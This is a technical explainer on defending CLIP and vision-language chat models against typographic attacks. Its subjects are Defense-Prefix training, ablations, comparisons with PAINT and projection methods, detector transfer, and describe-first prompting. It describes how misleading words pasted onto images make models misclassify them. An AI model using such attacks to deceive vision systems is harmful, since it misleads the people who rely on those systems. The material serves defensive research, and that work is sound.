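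The alternative is to transcribe the writing in the picture with text-recognition software and put the result into the captions. If the software reads "mouse", the user needs only 2,000 captions for 1,000 classes, and "beetle" is no harder to handle than "bee". However, the text encoder must process 1,000 new captions for every new word, and a picture with several words needs a set for each. If the software misses a handwritten note, CLIP has only the plain captions and is as vulnerable as before.

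The user could write fewer captions by first using CLIP to shortlist classes. With the plain captions, CLIP will often rank both the object and the attack word near the top, so the user could take the top five classes and write captions only for pairings among them. That adds 25 captions instead of a million. But these pairings would include the reversed pairs that Set 2 left out, so the method needs testing before anyone relies on it.

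### Wording that does not name the word

Using one phrase for every picture, such as "a photo of a ___ with misleading text on it", would be much easier because it needs no text reader or extra captions.

The geometry is discouraging, though. Suppose the phrase adds the same vector **g** to every caption, and the resulting vectors all have the same length *L*. The picture's cosine with class *i* becomes

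$$\frac{\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{L}$$

The term **g**·**x** is the same for every class, so it can't change their order. If **g**·**x** is 0.20 and *L* is 1.73, the dog's cosine goes from 0.25 to 0.260 and the mouse's from 0.27 to 0.272. The mouse's lead shrinks, but "mouse" is still the answer. Naming the attack word can change the order, because that word overlaps with one class name much more than with the others.

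Real text encoders are more complex than this, and well-chosen words might do better. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, searched for "defense words" that make models like CLIP more resistant to adversarial examples when appended to existing prompts. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to cause errors, often through pixel changes too small to notice.

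That is weak evidence about written words, because altered pixels and written words affect CLIP differently. Fort found that tiny pixel changes across a whole picture easily overrode a sticker, but changes confined to the sticker often failed, and CLIP could still read the word. A phrase that protects against altered pixels may therefore do nothing against a legible label.

To reduce the effect of written words in an image, the words added to a template would have to change how the text encoder represents the class name, so that "mouse" matches images of the animal more and images of the written word less. It is hard to guess which ordinary words, if any, would do that. Defense-Prefix uses training to find a vector that does, which doesn't have to correspond to any real word.

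## Training a prefix token for CLIP

Azuma and Matsui made Defense-Prefix (DP) by freezing both of CLIP's encoders and training only a word vector that goes before the class name. In ViT-B/32, that vector has 512 parameters, while the whole model has about 151 million.

CLIP's text encoder splits a caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, then turns these vectors into a single vector for the caption. To insert the prefix, a programmer can put a placeholder token before the class name and replace its vector with the DP vector after the lookup.

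*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes DP as an extension of class-prefix learning, an idea mostly used in image generation. There, the prefix ties the class name to one subject, so that "a [V] dog" produces pictures of one particular dog. DP is meant to keep the meaning of "dog" unchanged.

### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly the current vector performs, and training adjusts the vector to reduce it. DP needs two losses because it has to keep written words from misleading CLIP without changing its answers on ordinary pictures.

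Let **x** be the vector of a clean picture and **x′** the vector of the same picture with an attack word on it. Let *p*ᵢ be CLIP's usual softmax probability for class *i*, computed from the captions without the prefix, and *q*ᵢ the probability given by the same formula with the prefix in every caption.

The defense loss is the cross-entropy on attacked pictures. If *c* is the correct class, it is

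$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log q_c(\mathbf{x}')$$

The loss is small when CLIP, using captions with the prefix, assigns the correct class a high probability despite the writing. In the earlier invented example, CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 12% when the dog wore a "mouse" tag, for a loss of 2.13. If the prefix brought "dog" back to 88%, the loss would be 0.13.

The identity loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

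$$L_{\text{identity}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(\mathbf{x}) \log \frac{p_i(\mathbf{x})}{q_i(\mathbf{x})}$$

The identity loss compares CLIP's predictions on the clean picture with and without the prefix, and it is zero only if they are identical. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 88% for the untagged dog without the prefix. If the prefix lowered this to 73%, the loss would be about 0.07. If the prefix raised it to 95%, the loss would still be about 0.04, even though the prediction had improved. Because the loss doesn't use the correct labels, it preserves CLIP's existing predictions, including the mistakes.

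Training minimises the sum of the two, averaged over the pictures in a batch, with a weight λ of 3.0 on the identity loss:

$$L = L_{\text{defense}} + \lambda L_{\text{identity}}$$

### The recipe

Azuma and Matsui trained the vector on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and roughly 1,300 training photographs in each. The steps are:

1. Resize each photograph so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, using bicubic interpolation, and crop the central 224 by 224 pixels.
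2. Make an attacked copy by writing a wrong class name on it. Choose the name at random from the other 99 classes, the font from Roman, Courier and Times, the size from 20 to 40 points, and the colour from eight options. Outline the letters with a 1-point shadow in another colour, and place the word at random where all of it is visible.
3. Take a batch of 512 photographs and their attacked copies. Draw one of 81 templates at random, and write the 100 class captions both with and without the prefix.
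4. Compute the two losses and add them with the weight of 3.0.
5. Work out how each of the 512 numbers in the DP vector affects the total, and adjust them by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002. Leave everything else in CLIP unchanged.
6. Repeat for 10 passes through the data (epochs).

This comes to about 2,500 updates, which Azuma and Matsui ran on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The frozen text encoder still has to run in every update, because the DP vector affects the loss through it. The image encoder doesn't have to if the attacked copies stay the same from one epoch to the next, since one can then compute all the image vectors once and store them.

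The 81 templates include "a photo of a ___", "a tattoo of the ___", "a plushie ___" and the class name alone. The variety presumably stops the vector from depending on the particular words around it, though the published ablations don't test this. After training, Azuma and Matsui used one template for each test set. They released their code and datasets.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) retrained DP for a larger CLIP model, an OpenCLIP ViT-L. They kept the learning rate of 0.002 and the 3-to-1 weighting but used far smaller batches, of 64 images, and trained for 6 epochs. This resulted in roughly 12,000 updates, almost five times as many as in the original recipe.

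### What each choice contributes

Azuma and Matsui ran several ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much that part matters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten datasets for the clean and synthetic columns and over three sets of photographs for the real attack images. A dash means they didn't report the figure.

| Version | Clean | Synthetic attack | Real attack |
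|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP without a prefix | 61.55 | 34.59 | 46.82 |
| Standard DP (λ = 3.0) | 60.91 | 44.20 | 64.52 |
| No identity loss | 55.43 | – | – |
| No defense loss | 61.72 | 35.19 | 51.16 |
| Prefix at the start of the caption | 60.50 | 44.13 | 63.11 |
| Prefix at the end of the caption | 61.09 | 37.82 | 55.69 |
| Two prefix tokens | 59.57 | 43.41 | 60.41 |
| Three prefix tokens | 47.30 | 34.23 | 48.07 |
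| λ = 2.0 | 60.93 | 45.31 | 63.21 |
| λ = 2.5 | 61.75 | 44.73 | 62.73 |
| λ = 3.5 | 61.21 | 44.72 | 64.16 |
| λ = 4.0 | 61.37 | 44.82 | 64.71 |

Small differences in the last column mean little. The average gives equal weight to sets of 1,000, 171 and 110 photographs, so its 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Azuma and Matsui also report only one figure per version, so it is unclear how much retraining a version would change its results.

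Without **the identity loss**, the prefix lowers clean accuracy by 6.12 points instead of 0.64. Accuracy hardly changes on pet breeds but drops from 40.64% to 30.80% on a collection of textures. Even on ImageNet, which contains all the training classes, it falls from 62.48% to 55.81%. The likely reason is that the defense loss covers only pictures with a word on them, so it doesn't constrain what the prefix does to clean ones. Figures for accuracy under attack without the identity loss are missing, so it is unclear whether dropping it improves that accuracy.

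The defense loss provides most of the protection. With the identity loss alone, accuracy rises by only 0.60 points on synthetic attacks. It rises by 4.34 points on real attack images, which is surprising because nothing in that version trains the vector to resist writing, but this gain is close to the margin of error.

Moving the prefix from before the class name to the end of the caption lowers accuracy by almost 9 points on real attack images and more than 6 on synthetic ones. Azuma and Matsui don't explain this, but the design of CLIP's text encoder suggests a reason. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A prefix before the class name can therefore change how the encoder processes the name, while one at the end can affect only the final step, in which the encoder combines the whole caption into one vector. A prefix at the start of the caption can also affect the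 class name, and it does about as well as one directly before the name.

**The number of tokens** should be one. Adding a second lowers all three scores a little. With a third, clean accuracy falls to 47.30%, and accuracy on synthetic attacks falls slightly below that of CLIP with no prefix. Extra tokens may let the prefix overfit ImageNet-100, or training may have gone wrong with three tokens. Scores on ImageNet-100 would help to separate these explanations, because an overfitted prefix would still do well there.

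**The loss weight** makes little difference between 2 and 4. Clean accuracy varies by at most 0.84 points and accuracy on real attack images by at most 1.98, with no steady trend. The chosen value was 3.0, although 4.0 scores slightly higher on all three measures. Someone training a new prefix can start with 3.0 and spend their time on other settings.

### How this differs from CoOp

Most research on learned prompts for CLIP builds on Context Optimization, or CoOp. As *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) explains, CoOp also freezes both encoders and trains vectors on the text side. But it replaces the handwritten part of the caption. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) writes such a prompt as

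$$\{\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_M, [\text{class name}]\}$$

where the *M* learned vectors stand in for "a photo of a". With 16 vectors, a common choice, there are 8,192 numbers to train in ViT-B/32.

CoOp is meant to raise accuracy on one task. The user trains the context on labelled pictures for that task, such as pictures of flowers, and needs another context for a different task, such as classifying satellite pictures. CoOp's developers later found that a context trained on some of a dataset's classes did worse than a handwritten template on the remaining classes.

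DP keeps the handwritten template and adds one learned vector to it. Azuma and Matsui trained the vector once, on ImageNet-100, then used it in the usual templates for all ten test datasets, including those of aircraft models and satellite images. Accuracy under synthetic attack rose on all ten, although many of the test classes had not appeared in training.

The training pictures also differ. DP computes its cross-entropy loss on pictures in which the writing is always wrong, while CoOp uses ordinary pictures. If none of these ordinary pictures contain misleading words, CoOp's training doesn't discourage CLIP from relying on writing, and may encourage it where the pictures contain helpful written labels.

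One could also train a CoOp-style context on attacked pictures. It might generalize poorly to other datasets, as the poor results with two and three prefix tokens suggest, but this is weak evidence because those versions still had a handwritten template around the tokens.

### Why one vector can work for many classes

DP, like the phrase "with misleading text on it", is the same in every caption, so it can work only if it shifts the text encoder's output differently for each class name.

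CLIP's text encoder learned from its training captions to combine words like "toy" with nouns, so "toy" affects a caption about a car differently from one about a giraffe. A prefix placed before the class name can use this ability. If training finds a vector that makes "[DP] dog" less sensitive to the written word "dog", the vector may well have a similar effect on "[DP] teapot", even if no teapot appeared in training. The position ablation is consistent with this explanation, since the prefix works much better where it can affect how the encoder processes the name.

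The prefix doesn't need to cancel the writing completely. In the invented example, the tag turned a lead of 0.02 for "dog" into a deficit of 0.02, a change of 0.04. If the prefix leaves a fraction *r* of that effect and changes nothing else, the lead of "dog" is

$$0.02 - 0.04r$$

This is positive whenever *r* is below one half. If a third of the effect remains, "dog" leads by about 0.007 and gets a probability of 66%. A prefix that only partly weakens the effect of writing can correct many answers, but it will fail on pictures where the word has a stronger effect or the object would be barely ahead without it.

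The small size of the prefix probably also helps. Its 512 numbers leave little room to store facts about 100 particular classes, and the identity loss penalises changes to CLIP's predictions on clean pictures. Varying the templates and attack words may help too. The ablations cover only the number of tokens and the identity loss, so it is hard to say how much each of the other choices contributes.

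The vector transfers between classes, but not between CLIP models. Lu and colleagues point out that a learned prefix is specific to its model and closely tied to CLIP's representation space. Token vectors often differ in length between models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, uses 768 numbers per token, compared with 512 in ViT-B/32. Even when the lengths match, separately trained text encoders will generally use the numbers differently. The prefix can still work with a different image encoder, as long as the new encoder's vectors still match the old captions. Azuma and Matsui relied on this when they applied DP to an object detector whose image encoder was a further-trained version of CLIP's.

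### What the vector may encode

Nobody has established what the DP vector means. Azuma and Matsui investigated it with VQGAN+CLIP, a system that adjusts a generated picture until CLIP scores it as similar to a given caption. Plain captions for "peas", "corn" and "flower" produced pictures that showed the objects but also contained the written words. Adding the prefix kept the objects but turned the words into nonsense strings. Azuma and Matsui conclude that the prefix destroys the information about text while class names keep most of their original meaning.

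That is a reasonable reading of a few sample pictures, and it fits the idea that the prefix weakens the link between a class name and its spelling. But the prefix might instead mean something like "with a different word written on it", which is true of every attacked picture in the training set. A generator given that caption would also produce lettering that doesn't spell the class name. If the prefix does mean this, DP would be a compact version of the captions that mention the writing, but one that doesn't require knowing the attack word.

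Both ideas are conjecture, but one could test them with pictures of a single word on a blank background. If the prefix weakens the link to spelling, "a photo of a [DP] mouse" should match the written word "mouse" less well than the plain caption does, and its match with an unrelated word such as "pen" should barely change. If the prefix means "with a different word", the match with "pen" should rise.

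Hufe and colleagues suggest that the vector also encodes features that help with ImageNet-100 in particular, which would explain why the prefix helps less on some other datasets. When they trained DP on ViT-L, clean accuracy rose by 1.94 points on ImageNet-100 but fell by 3.42 on aircraft models. However, Liu and colleagues report that DP lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy by 0.2 points on the same kind of model, with changes between −0.6 and +0.6 across five models. The gain that prompted the suggestion may therefore come from one training run or its settings.

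### Later learned prompts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer prompt trained specifically against written words. The only learned prompt among the defenses Liu and colleagues compared in November 2026 was DP, from 2023. They and others have moved to methods that intervene in the image encoder's attention heads. One of their reasons is that training DP requires pictures with class labels, while their method finds the relevant heads using unlabelled pictures.

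Research on learned prompts has continued mainly as a defense against small pixel changes rather than written words. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tunes the text prompt of CLIP-like models for this purpose. In the formulation that *Learning What Not to Learn* uses for such adversarial prompt tuning, training looks for the prompt **v** that does best against the most harmful small change δ:

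$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L_{\text{ce}}(x + \delta, \mathbf{v}, y)\right]$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its label, *L*_ce the cross-entropy and ε the largest change allowed. DP's defense loss has almost the same form, with a pasted word in place of δ. The main difference is that adversarial training uses the inner maximum to find the worst change to each picture, whereas Azuma and Matsui paste on a random wrong class name. Many of those names will do little to mislead CLIP. One could instead try several names on each picture and train on the most misleading one, though this would take more image-encoder computation. There seem to be no results for this with written words.

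*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2026) combines adversarial training with a penalty that pulls the learned prompts towards handwritten ones. The penalty serves a similar purpose to the identity loss, which keeps CLIP's predictions with the prefix close to its predictions with the handwritten template alone. Other work adds trained parts on the image side. *NAP-Tuning* (2025) extends an earlier text-only method to the visual pathway as well, with small modules that clean up features inside the network. Unlike DP, this approach makes stored image vectors obsolete.

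As with the defense words that Zhou and colleagues searched for, protection against altered pixels may not extend to a sticker or a sign.

*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* deals with misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. Written words are another such cue, so this work is closer to the problem of writing. The method uses a vision-language model to guess which cue each training picture contains, gives more weight to the groups of pictures that CLIP misclassifies, and then trains the prompt. In principle, it could use naturally occurring labels and watermarks instead of pasted class names. The prompt would still be specific to one task, like CoOp's, unless someone added a way to make it transfer.

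Two other projects also use training against typographic attacks, but not to learn a prefix token. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) makes its attack images with Azuma and Matsui's code and trains the model to prefer the original caption to one naming the attack word. It reports gains of up to 19.63 points over the best earlier method, including DP. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* trains an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. Adding "Ignoring text, what is the object?" significantly raised its accuracy on ImageNet pictures with a misleading sticker. Changing the wording can alter the image vector from this encoder, unlike CLIP's, but this required training a new image encoder.

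## How much the trained prefix recovers in classification and detection

To use a trained DP vector, a system inserts it before the class name in every caption, runs the captions through the text encoder once and saves the resulting class vectors. Classification then works as before, and each comparison takes the same amount of computation as it did without the prefix. A system with 1,000 classes has to encode 1,000 captions, regardless of how many images are in its archive.

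The prefix doesn't change the image vectors, so the same archive works for captions with or without it. A user could include the prefix to search for objects, and leave it out to find signs that say "pharmacy".

Azuma and Matsui compared DP with two earlier methods that act on the image side. One is PAINT, which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. It blends the image encoder's original weights with those from further training (fine-tuning) on attacked pictures:

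$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully fine-tuned model). Ilharco and colleagues choose its value by measuring accuracy on held-out images.

The other competing method is the projection by Materzyńska and colleagues, which multiplies CLIP's output vectors by a learned matrix. Like PAINT, it requires updating stored image vectors, which Azuma and Matsui object to, but the update is a single matrix multiplication per vector and doesn't require the original pictures.

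### Words added by software

All three methods ran on ViT-B/32. For PAINT, Azuma and Matsui fine-tuned the encoder on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, which they had also used for DP, and set α to 0.35. For the projection, they used the published matrix, which its developers had trained on ImageNet and 182,329 English words. The table gives accuracy on the ten synthetic test sets and DP's recovered share, both in per cent.

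| Test set | Clean | Attacked | DP | Recovered share | PAINT | Projection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 88.64 | 63.97 | 79.54 | 63 | 83.57 | 74.73 |
| Pets | 87.35 | 58.95 | 72.88 | 49 | 76.53 | 63.61 |
| ImageNet | 62.02 | 39.10 | 49.83 | 47 | 55.90 | 44.91 |
| Aircraft | 18.99 | 10.83 | 14.49 | 45 | 14.46 | 8.28 |
| Food | 84.14 | 56.27 | 67.79 | 41 | 72.94 | 43.41 |
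| Flowers | 66.32 | 31.32 | 44.12 | 37 | 54.92 | 34.95 |
| Scenes | 61.74 | 34.02 | 43.50 | 34 | 53.62 | 39.52 |
| Textures | 44.57 | 25.53 | 31.60 | 32 | 36.60 | 33.03 |
| Cars | 58.72 | 21.02 | 28.64 | 20 | 33.44 | 15.79 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 42.98 | 4.86 | 9.65 | 13 | 17.31 | 16.22 |
| Average | 61.55 | 34.59 | 44.20 | 36 | 49.93 | 37.44 |

DP helps on every dataset, but PAINT does better on nine of the ten and ties with it on aircraft. On average, PAINT recovers 57% of the lost accuracy and the projection recovers 11%. The projection lowers accuracy under attack on food, cars and aircraft, which is consistent with its loss of about 12 points on clean pictures.

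DP does best on everyday objects, pets and ImageNet, perhaps because their class names most resemble those in its training set. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes, the attack pushes CLIP's accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, and the prefix only brings it back to about that level.

### Photographs of labelled objects

The order changes on real attack images. The percentages below are accuracies under attack. The last row averages over all photographs, and the row above it averages over the sets.

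| Photographs | Number | CLIP | DP | PAINT | Projection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Published with the projection | 171 | 43.27 | 71.93 | 53.22 | 77.78 |
| Published with PAINT | 110 | 50.00 | 63.64 | 58.18 | 55.45 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 47.20 | 58.00 | 53.60 | 57.60 |
| Average of the three sets | – | 46.82 | 64.52 | 55.00 | 63.61 |
| All photographs together | 1,281 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 53.9 | 60.1 |

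Azuma and Matsui report that DP gains 17.70 points on average across the three sets. With all the photographs counted equally, the gain is about 13 points. The reported average is higher because a third of its weight goes to the 171 photographs published with the projection, on which DP gains almost 29 points. These photographs are a narrow test because they show few different objects and attack words.

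Each set of photographs was also made by the developers of one of the methods being compared. The projection does best on its developers' photographs, but DP has its narrowest win on RTA-100, which its developers, Azuma and Matsui, made. DP beats PAINT even on the PAINT photographs. Over all 1,281 photographs, DP gets 773 right and the projection 770, which is effectively a tie.

The lack of clean accuracies for these photographs rules out an exact recovered share, but one can work out a minimum. Clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, so on RTA-100 the share is at least

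$$\frac{58.00 - 47.20}{100 - 47.20} \approx 0.20$$

If CLIP's clean accuracy were 90%, the share would be about 25%. Even with the prefix, CLIP still misclassifies 42% of these photographs.

In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues reprinted the scores of DP, PAINT and the projection instead of rerunning the methods, so the matching scores in the two papers are not independent confirmation. Their own mirror-image method, which needs no training, averaged 50.09% on the synthetic sets and 68.69% on the real ones, both higher than DP's scores.

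### Does the look of the text explain the difference?

PAINT scores almost 6 points higher than DP on synthetic attacks but more than 9 points lower on average across real ones. Azuma and Matsui conclude that DP is more robust to changes in the appearance of text.

This is plausible because the synthetic test words had the same fonts, sizes, colours and outlines as the training words. PAINT adjusts the image encoder, which could learn to discount that style of lettering and then do less well with handwriting on a tag. DP adjusts only 512 numbers on the text side, so it can learn much less about what the training fonts look like. The type of object doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because PAINT also does better on Caltech101, where the objects are as ordinary as those in the photographs.

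But the projection is evidence against this explanation. Materzyńska and colleagues trained it only on text drawn by software, and it still does as well as DP on the photographs, so a method can cope with handwriting without changing the text side.

PAINT also did much better on real labels when its developers tested it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the larger ViT-L/14 on pictures of scenes with wrong class names pasted on them. Accuracy on their 110 real photographs rose by 41 points, although none of the classes in the photographs had appeared in training. PAINT gained only 8 points on the same photographs in Azuma and Matsui's test. Model size may explain much of the difference, since Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models were easier to mislead with text but also easier to patch.

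The settings could matter too. Azuma and Matsui don't explain why they set α to 0.35, and a higher value might have given more protection. They also give the length of PAINT's training as 3 epochs and as 2,400 batches of 16 pictures, which can't both be right. Three passes through ImageNet-100 would take about 24,000 such batches, and 2,400 would cover less than a third of the pictures once.

DP probably beats this version of PAINT on real labels, since it leads on all three sets. But its lead on RTA-100 is 4.4 points, about the margin of error for the difference between two such scores. The evidence is too weak to support the general claim about the appearance of text. SCAM would allow a more direct test, because it has the same words on the same notes in both handwriting and type. If the explanation is right, DP's advantage over PAINT should appear with the handwriting and shrink or vanish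 with the type.

### Transfer to an object detector

An object detector has to find the objects in a picture as well as name them. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) built one in *RegionCLIP* by training CLIP's image encoder to produce a useful vector for each box drawn around part of a picture. For training labels, they took object names from web captions, put them into templates such as "a photo of a kite", and used the original CLIP to find the best match for each box. The finished detector compares each box's vector with the class vectors, much as CLIP does with a whole picture.

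RegionCLIP is vulnerable to written words too. In one example from Azuma and Matsui, it labelled a car as a handbag. They tested it on two standard collections, COCO (65 categories in this test) and LVIS (1,203). They placed text inside the box around each object. The text was up to 80% as wide as the box, in a font they had not used to train DP. They then inserted the prefix before the class names and left the detector unchanged.

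The scores are average precisions (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100. AP is higher when a detector gives its correct boxes more confidence than its incorrect ones. The COCO scores are AP50, where a box counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The LVIS scores are mAP, which averages AP over several overlap requirements, from one half upwards.

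Azuma and Matsui ran each test once with the true boxes given to RegionCLIP, so it only had to name the objects, and once with boxes proposed by a separate network. The recovered share uses the usual formula with AP in place of accuracy.

| Boxes | Test set | Clean | Clean with DP | Attacked | Attacked with DP | Recovered share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Given | COCO | 65.5 | 65.6 | 25.0 | 41.0 | 40% |
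| Given | LVIS | 50.2 | 49.9 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 34% |
| Proposed | COCO | 29.6 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 18% |
| Proposed | LVIS | 11.1 | 11.3 | 5.17 | 6.25 | 18% |

The prefix has almost no effect on scores for clean images. The changes on LVIS are no larger than the differences between two runs of the detector without the prefix. For that detector, Zhong and colleagues themselves report 50.7 with given boxes and 11.3 with proposed ones.

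When the boxes are given, DP recovers shares close to the 36% average for synthetic attacks in classification. This is encouraging because DP still worked after Zhong and colleagues had retrained the image encoder on a different task.

With proposed boxes, which are closer to how people use a detector, the share is only 18%. Azuma and Matsui don't discuss the difference. One likely reason is that, besides having the right name, a box must now fit the object and rank above the false detections, and the prefix can't move a box. The network that proposes the boxes never receives the captions, so if the pasted text leads it to propose worse boxes, DP can't correct them.

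Azuma and Matsui say that neither PAINT nor the projection can be applied directly to RegionCLIP. This is clearly right for PAINT, which would require fine-tuning the detector's own encoder. The projection might need less work. One could train a matrix for the matching CLIP model and apply it to the box vectors and class vectors, though there seem to be no results for this. Wang and colleagues combined their mirror method with RegionCLIP without any training. They give no detection scores, but in their example the method corrected two labels. The detector had mistaken a price tag reading "papaya" for the fruit and a laptop screen showing the word "television" for a television set.

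### Which models can share a vector

DP works in RegionCLIP because Zhong and colleagues kept CLIP's text encoder frozen. They suggest that training the encoder as well might improve the detector, but the prefix would then probably need retraining.

Before reusing a prefix in a new system, one can check that the text encoder matches the original by encoding a few ordinary captions with both. If the results are identical, the prefix will have the same effect on the class vectors in both systems. One still needs to test it on attacked pictures, because how much it helps also depends on the new image encoder.

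Different versions of CLIP fail this check, so Azuma and Matsui trained one vector for ViT-B/32, which they used for classification, and another for RN50x4, which their RegionCLIP detector uses. The vector that Hufe and colleagues trained for OpenCLIP's ViT-L raised accuracy by 7.8 points on RTA-100, 10.0 on the PAINT photographs and 32.2 on the photographs published with the projection. The gain on the last set is again by far the largest, so averages that include it probably overstate what a user should expect. In 2026, Liu and colleagues also found average gains across five OpenCLIP models.

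Lu and colleagues point out that DP depends on a CLIP-style list of class names, which open-ended chat models don't use. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder but has no CLIP captions to insert the prefix into, so the user has to put any defence in the written request.

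## Instructing a chat model to ignore text, describe the image first or inspect it first

The three kinds of prompt differ mainly in how much the chat model has to write. It writes nothing extra when told to ignore text. With a describe-first prompt it first describes the picture, and with an inspect-first prompt it first reports any suspicious text or logos.

Describing the image first matters because the model's answer can draw on anything it has already written. If the model must reply with a single letter, an instruction to ignore text can influence only that letter. If it first writes "a brown dog with a yellow tag on its collar", it can use that description as well as the picture to choose its answer.

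### Telling the model to ignore the text

In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues told four chat models to ignore the text in the image. They used up to 1,000 pictures from each of five collections that require fine distinctions, such as between pet breeds or aircraft models. They put the misleading text on white strips above and below each picture, so it covered none of the picture itself. The models had to choose from a numbered list of classes and reply with only the number.

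The table gives accuracy in per cent before the instruction, averaged over the five collections, and the direction of the instruction's effect.

| Model | No text | Random wrong class name | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | largest gain |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | mild gain |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | loss |
| MiniGPT4-2 | 27.7 | 25.6 | loss |

With the instruction, none of the four models recovered the accuracy it had on images without text. Qraitem and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4-2 can't carry out the instruction. That explains why it didn't help them, but failing to follow it should have left their accuracy unchanged. Perhaps mentioning the text made these models rely on it more. Random class names had lowered MiniGPT4-2's accuracy by only 2 points, so it also had little to regain in that case.

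Westerhoff and colleagues instead added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their usual question about the SCAM photographs, which allows only "(a)" or "(b)" as a reply. The models' susceptibility stayed largely the same.

The wording may be part of the reason. The sentence gives a warning but no instruction, and it works only if the model has learned what a typographic attack is. "Ignore any text written in the image" would be clearer. But each group appears to have tried only one wording, so the effect of wording is unclear. The most robust models, such as GPT-4o, also had little room to improve.

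### Asking for a description first

Cheng and colleagues tested longer requests on 1,570 pictures, each with a multiple-choice question. The model had to name an object (500 pictures), give an object's colour (190), count objects (380) or reason with everyday knowledge (500). The researchers printed a wrong answer on each picture in white, 15-pixel type. The ordinary request was the question followed by "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly."

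They compared this with five other requests:

- Prompt 1: "Focus on the visual aspects of the image", with colours, shapes, composition and visual themes as examples. It ends with the same demand for a letter as the ordinary request.
- Prompt 2.1: "Provide a description of the image to answer the following question."
- Prompt 2.2: "Provide a detailed visual description of the image to answer the following question."
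- Prompt 2.3: the opening of Prompt 1, followed by Prompt 2.2.
- Prompt 3: Prompt 2.3, followed by an instruction to look more closely and add subtle details that the first description missed.

Prompt 1 directs the model to the visual content, but the model has to answer at once, without first writing anything about what it sees. This makes the prompt a useful comparison for describe-first prompts.

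The table gives average accuracy over the four kinds of question, in per cent, and the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, in percentage points. The gaps are as published, so a few differ slightly from what subtraction gives. The recovered share compares each attacked accuracy with the ordinary request's scores.

| Model | Request | Clean | Attacked | Gap | Recovered share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
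| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Ordinary | 87.3 | 45.2 | 42.3 | – |
| | Prompt 1 | 88.6 | 57.0 | 31.6 | 28% |
| | Prompt 2.1 | 93.4 | 69.3 | 24.1 | 57% |
| | Prompt 2.2 | 93.5 | 72.2 | 21.2 | 64% |
| | Prompt 2.3 | 92.8 | 73.1 | 19.7 | 66% |
| | Prompt 3 | 92.3 | 74.0 | 18.2 | 68% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | Ordinary | 86.87 | 54.03 | 32.84 | – |
| | Prompt 1 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 8% |
| | Prompt 2.1 | 94.2 | 75.6 | 18.6 | 66% |
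| | Prompt 2.2 | 93.5 | 77.4 | 16.0 | 71% |
| | Prompt 2.3 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 12.7 | 80% |
| | Prompt 3 | 92.6 | 81.2 | 11.3 | 83% |
| InstructBLIP | Ordinary | 88.0 | 60.9 | 27.1 | – |
| | Prompt 1 | 87.86 | 61.60 | 26.25 | 3% |
| | Prompt 2 | 84.61 | 69.64 | 14.97 | 32% |
| | Prompt 3 | 87.64 | 74.60 | 13.03 | 51% |

Most of the benefit comes from letting the model write a description. Prompt 1 helps LLaVA-1.5 somewhat but does almost nothing for InstructBLIP. Even the short Prompt 2.1 recovers more than half of the accuracy the two LLaVA models had lost. With Prompt 3, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 does about as well under attack as the 34-billion-parameter version does with the ordinary request (80.7%).

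The more elaborate requests bring smaller gains. On LLaVA-1.5, Prompts 2.2, 2.3 and 3 are within 2 points of each other under attack, which is about the margin of error for one of these averages. But they rank in the same order on LLaVA-1.6, so the small gains are probably real.

Prompts 2.1 to 3 ask for a description and also drop the demand that the model answer immediately with a letter, and no control separates these two changes. A prompt that asked the model to think step by step, without mentioning a description, would test whether describing the picture matters or whether any writing before the answer would have the same effect.

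### What happens to clean accuracy

The describe-first prompts also raised the two LLaVA models' accuracy on clean pictures by 5 to 7 points, with especially large gains in counting. With Prompt 3, LLaVA-1.5 answered 92.3% of the counting questions on clean pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% with the ordinary request. Writing a description first probably lets the model list the items before it gives a number.

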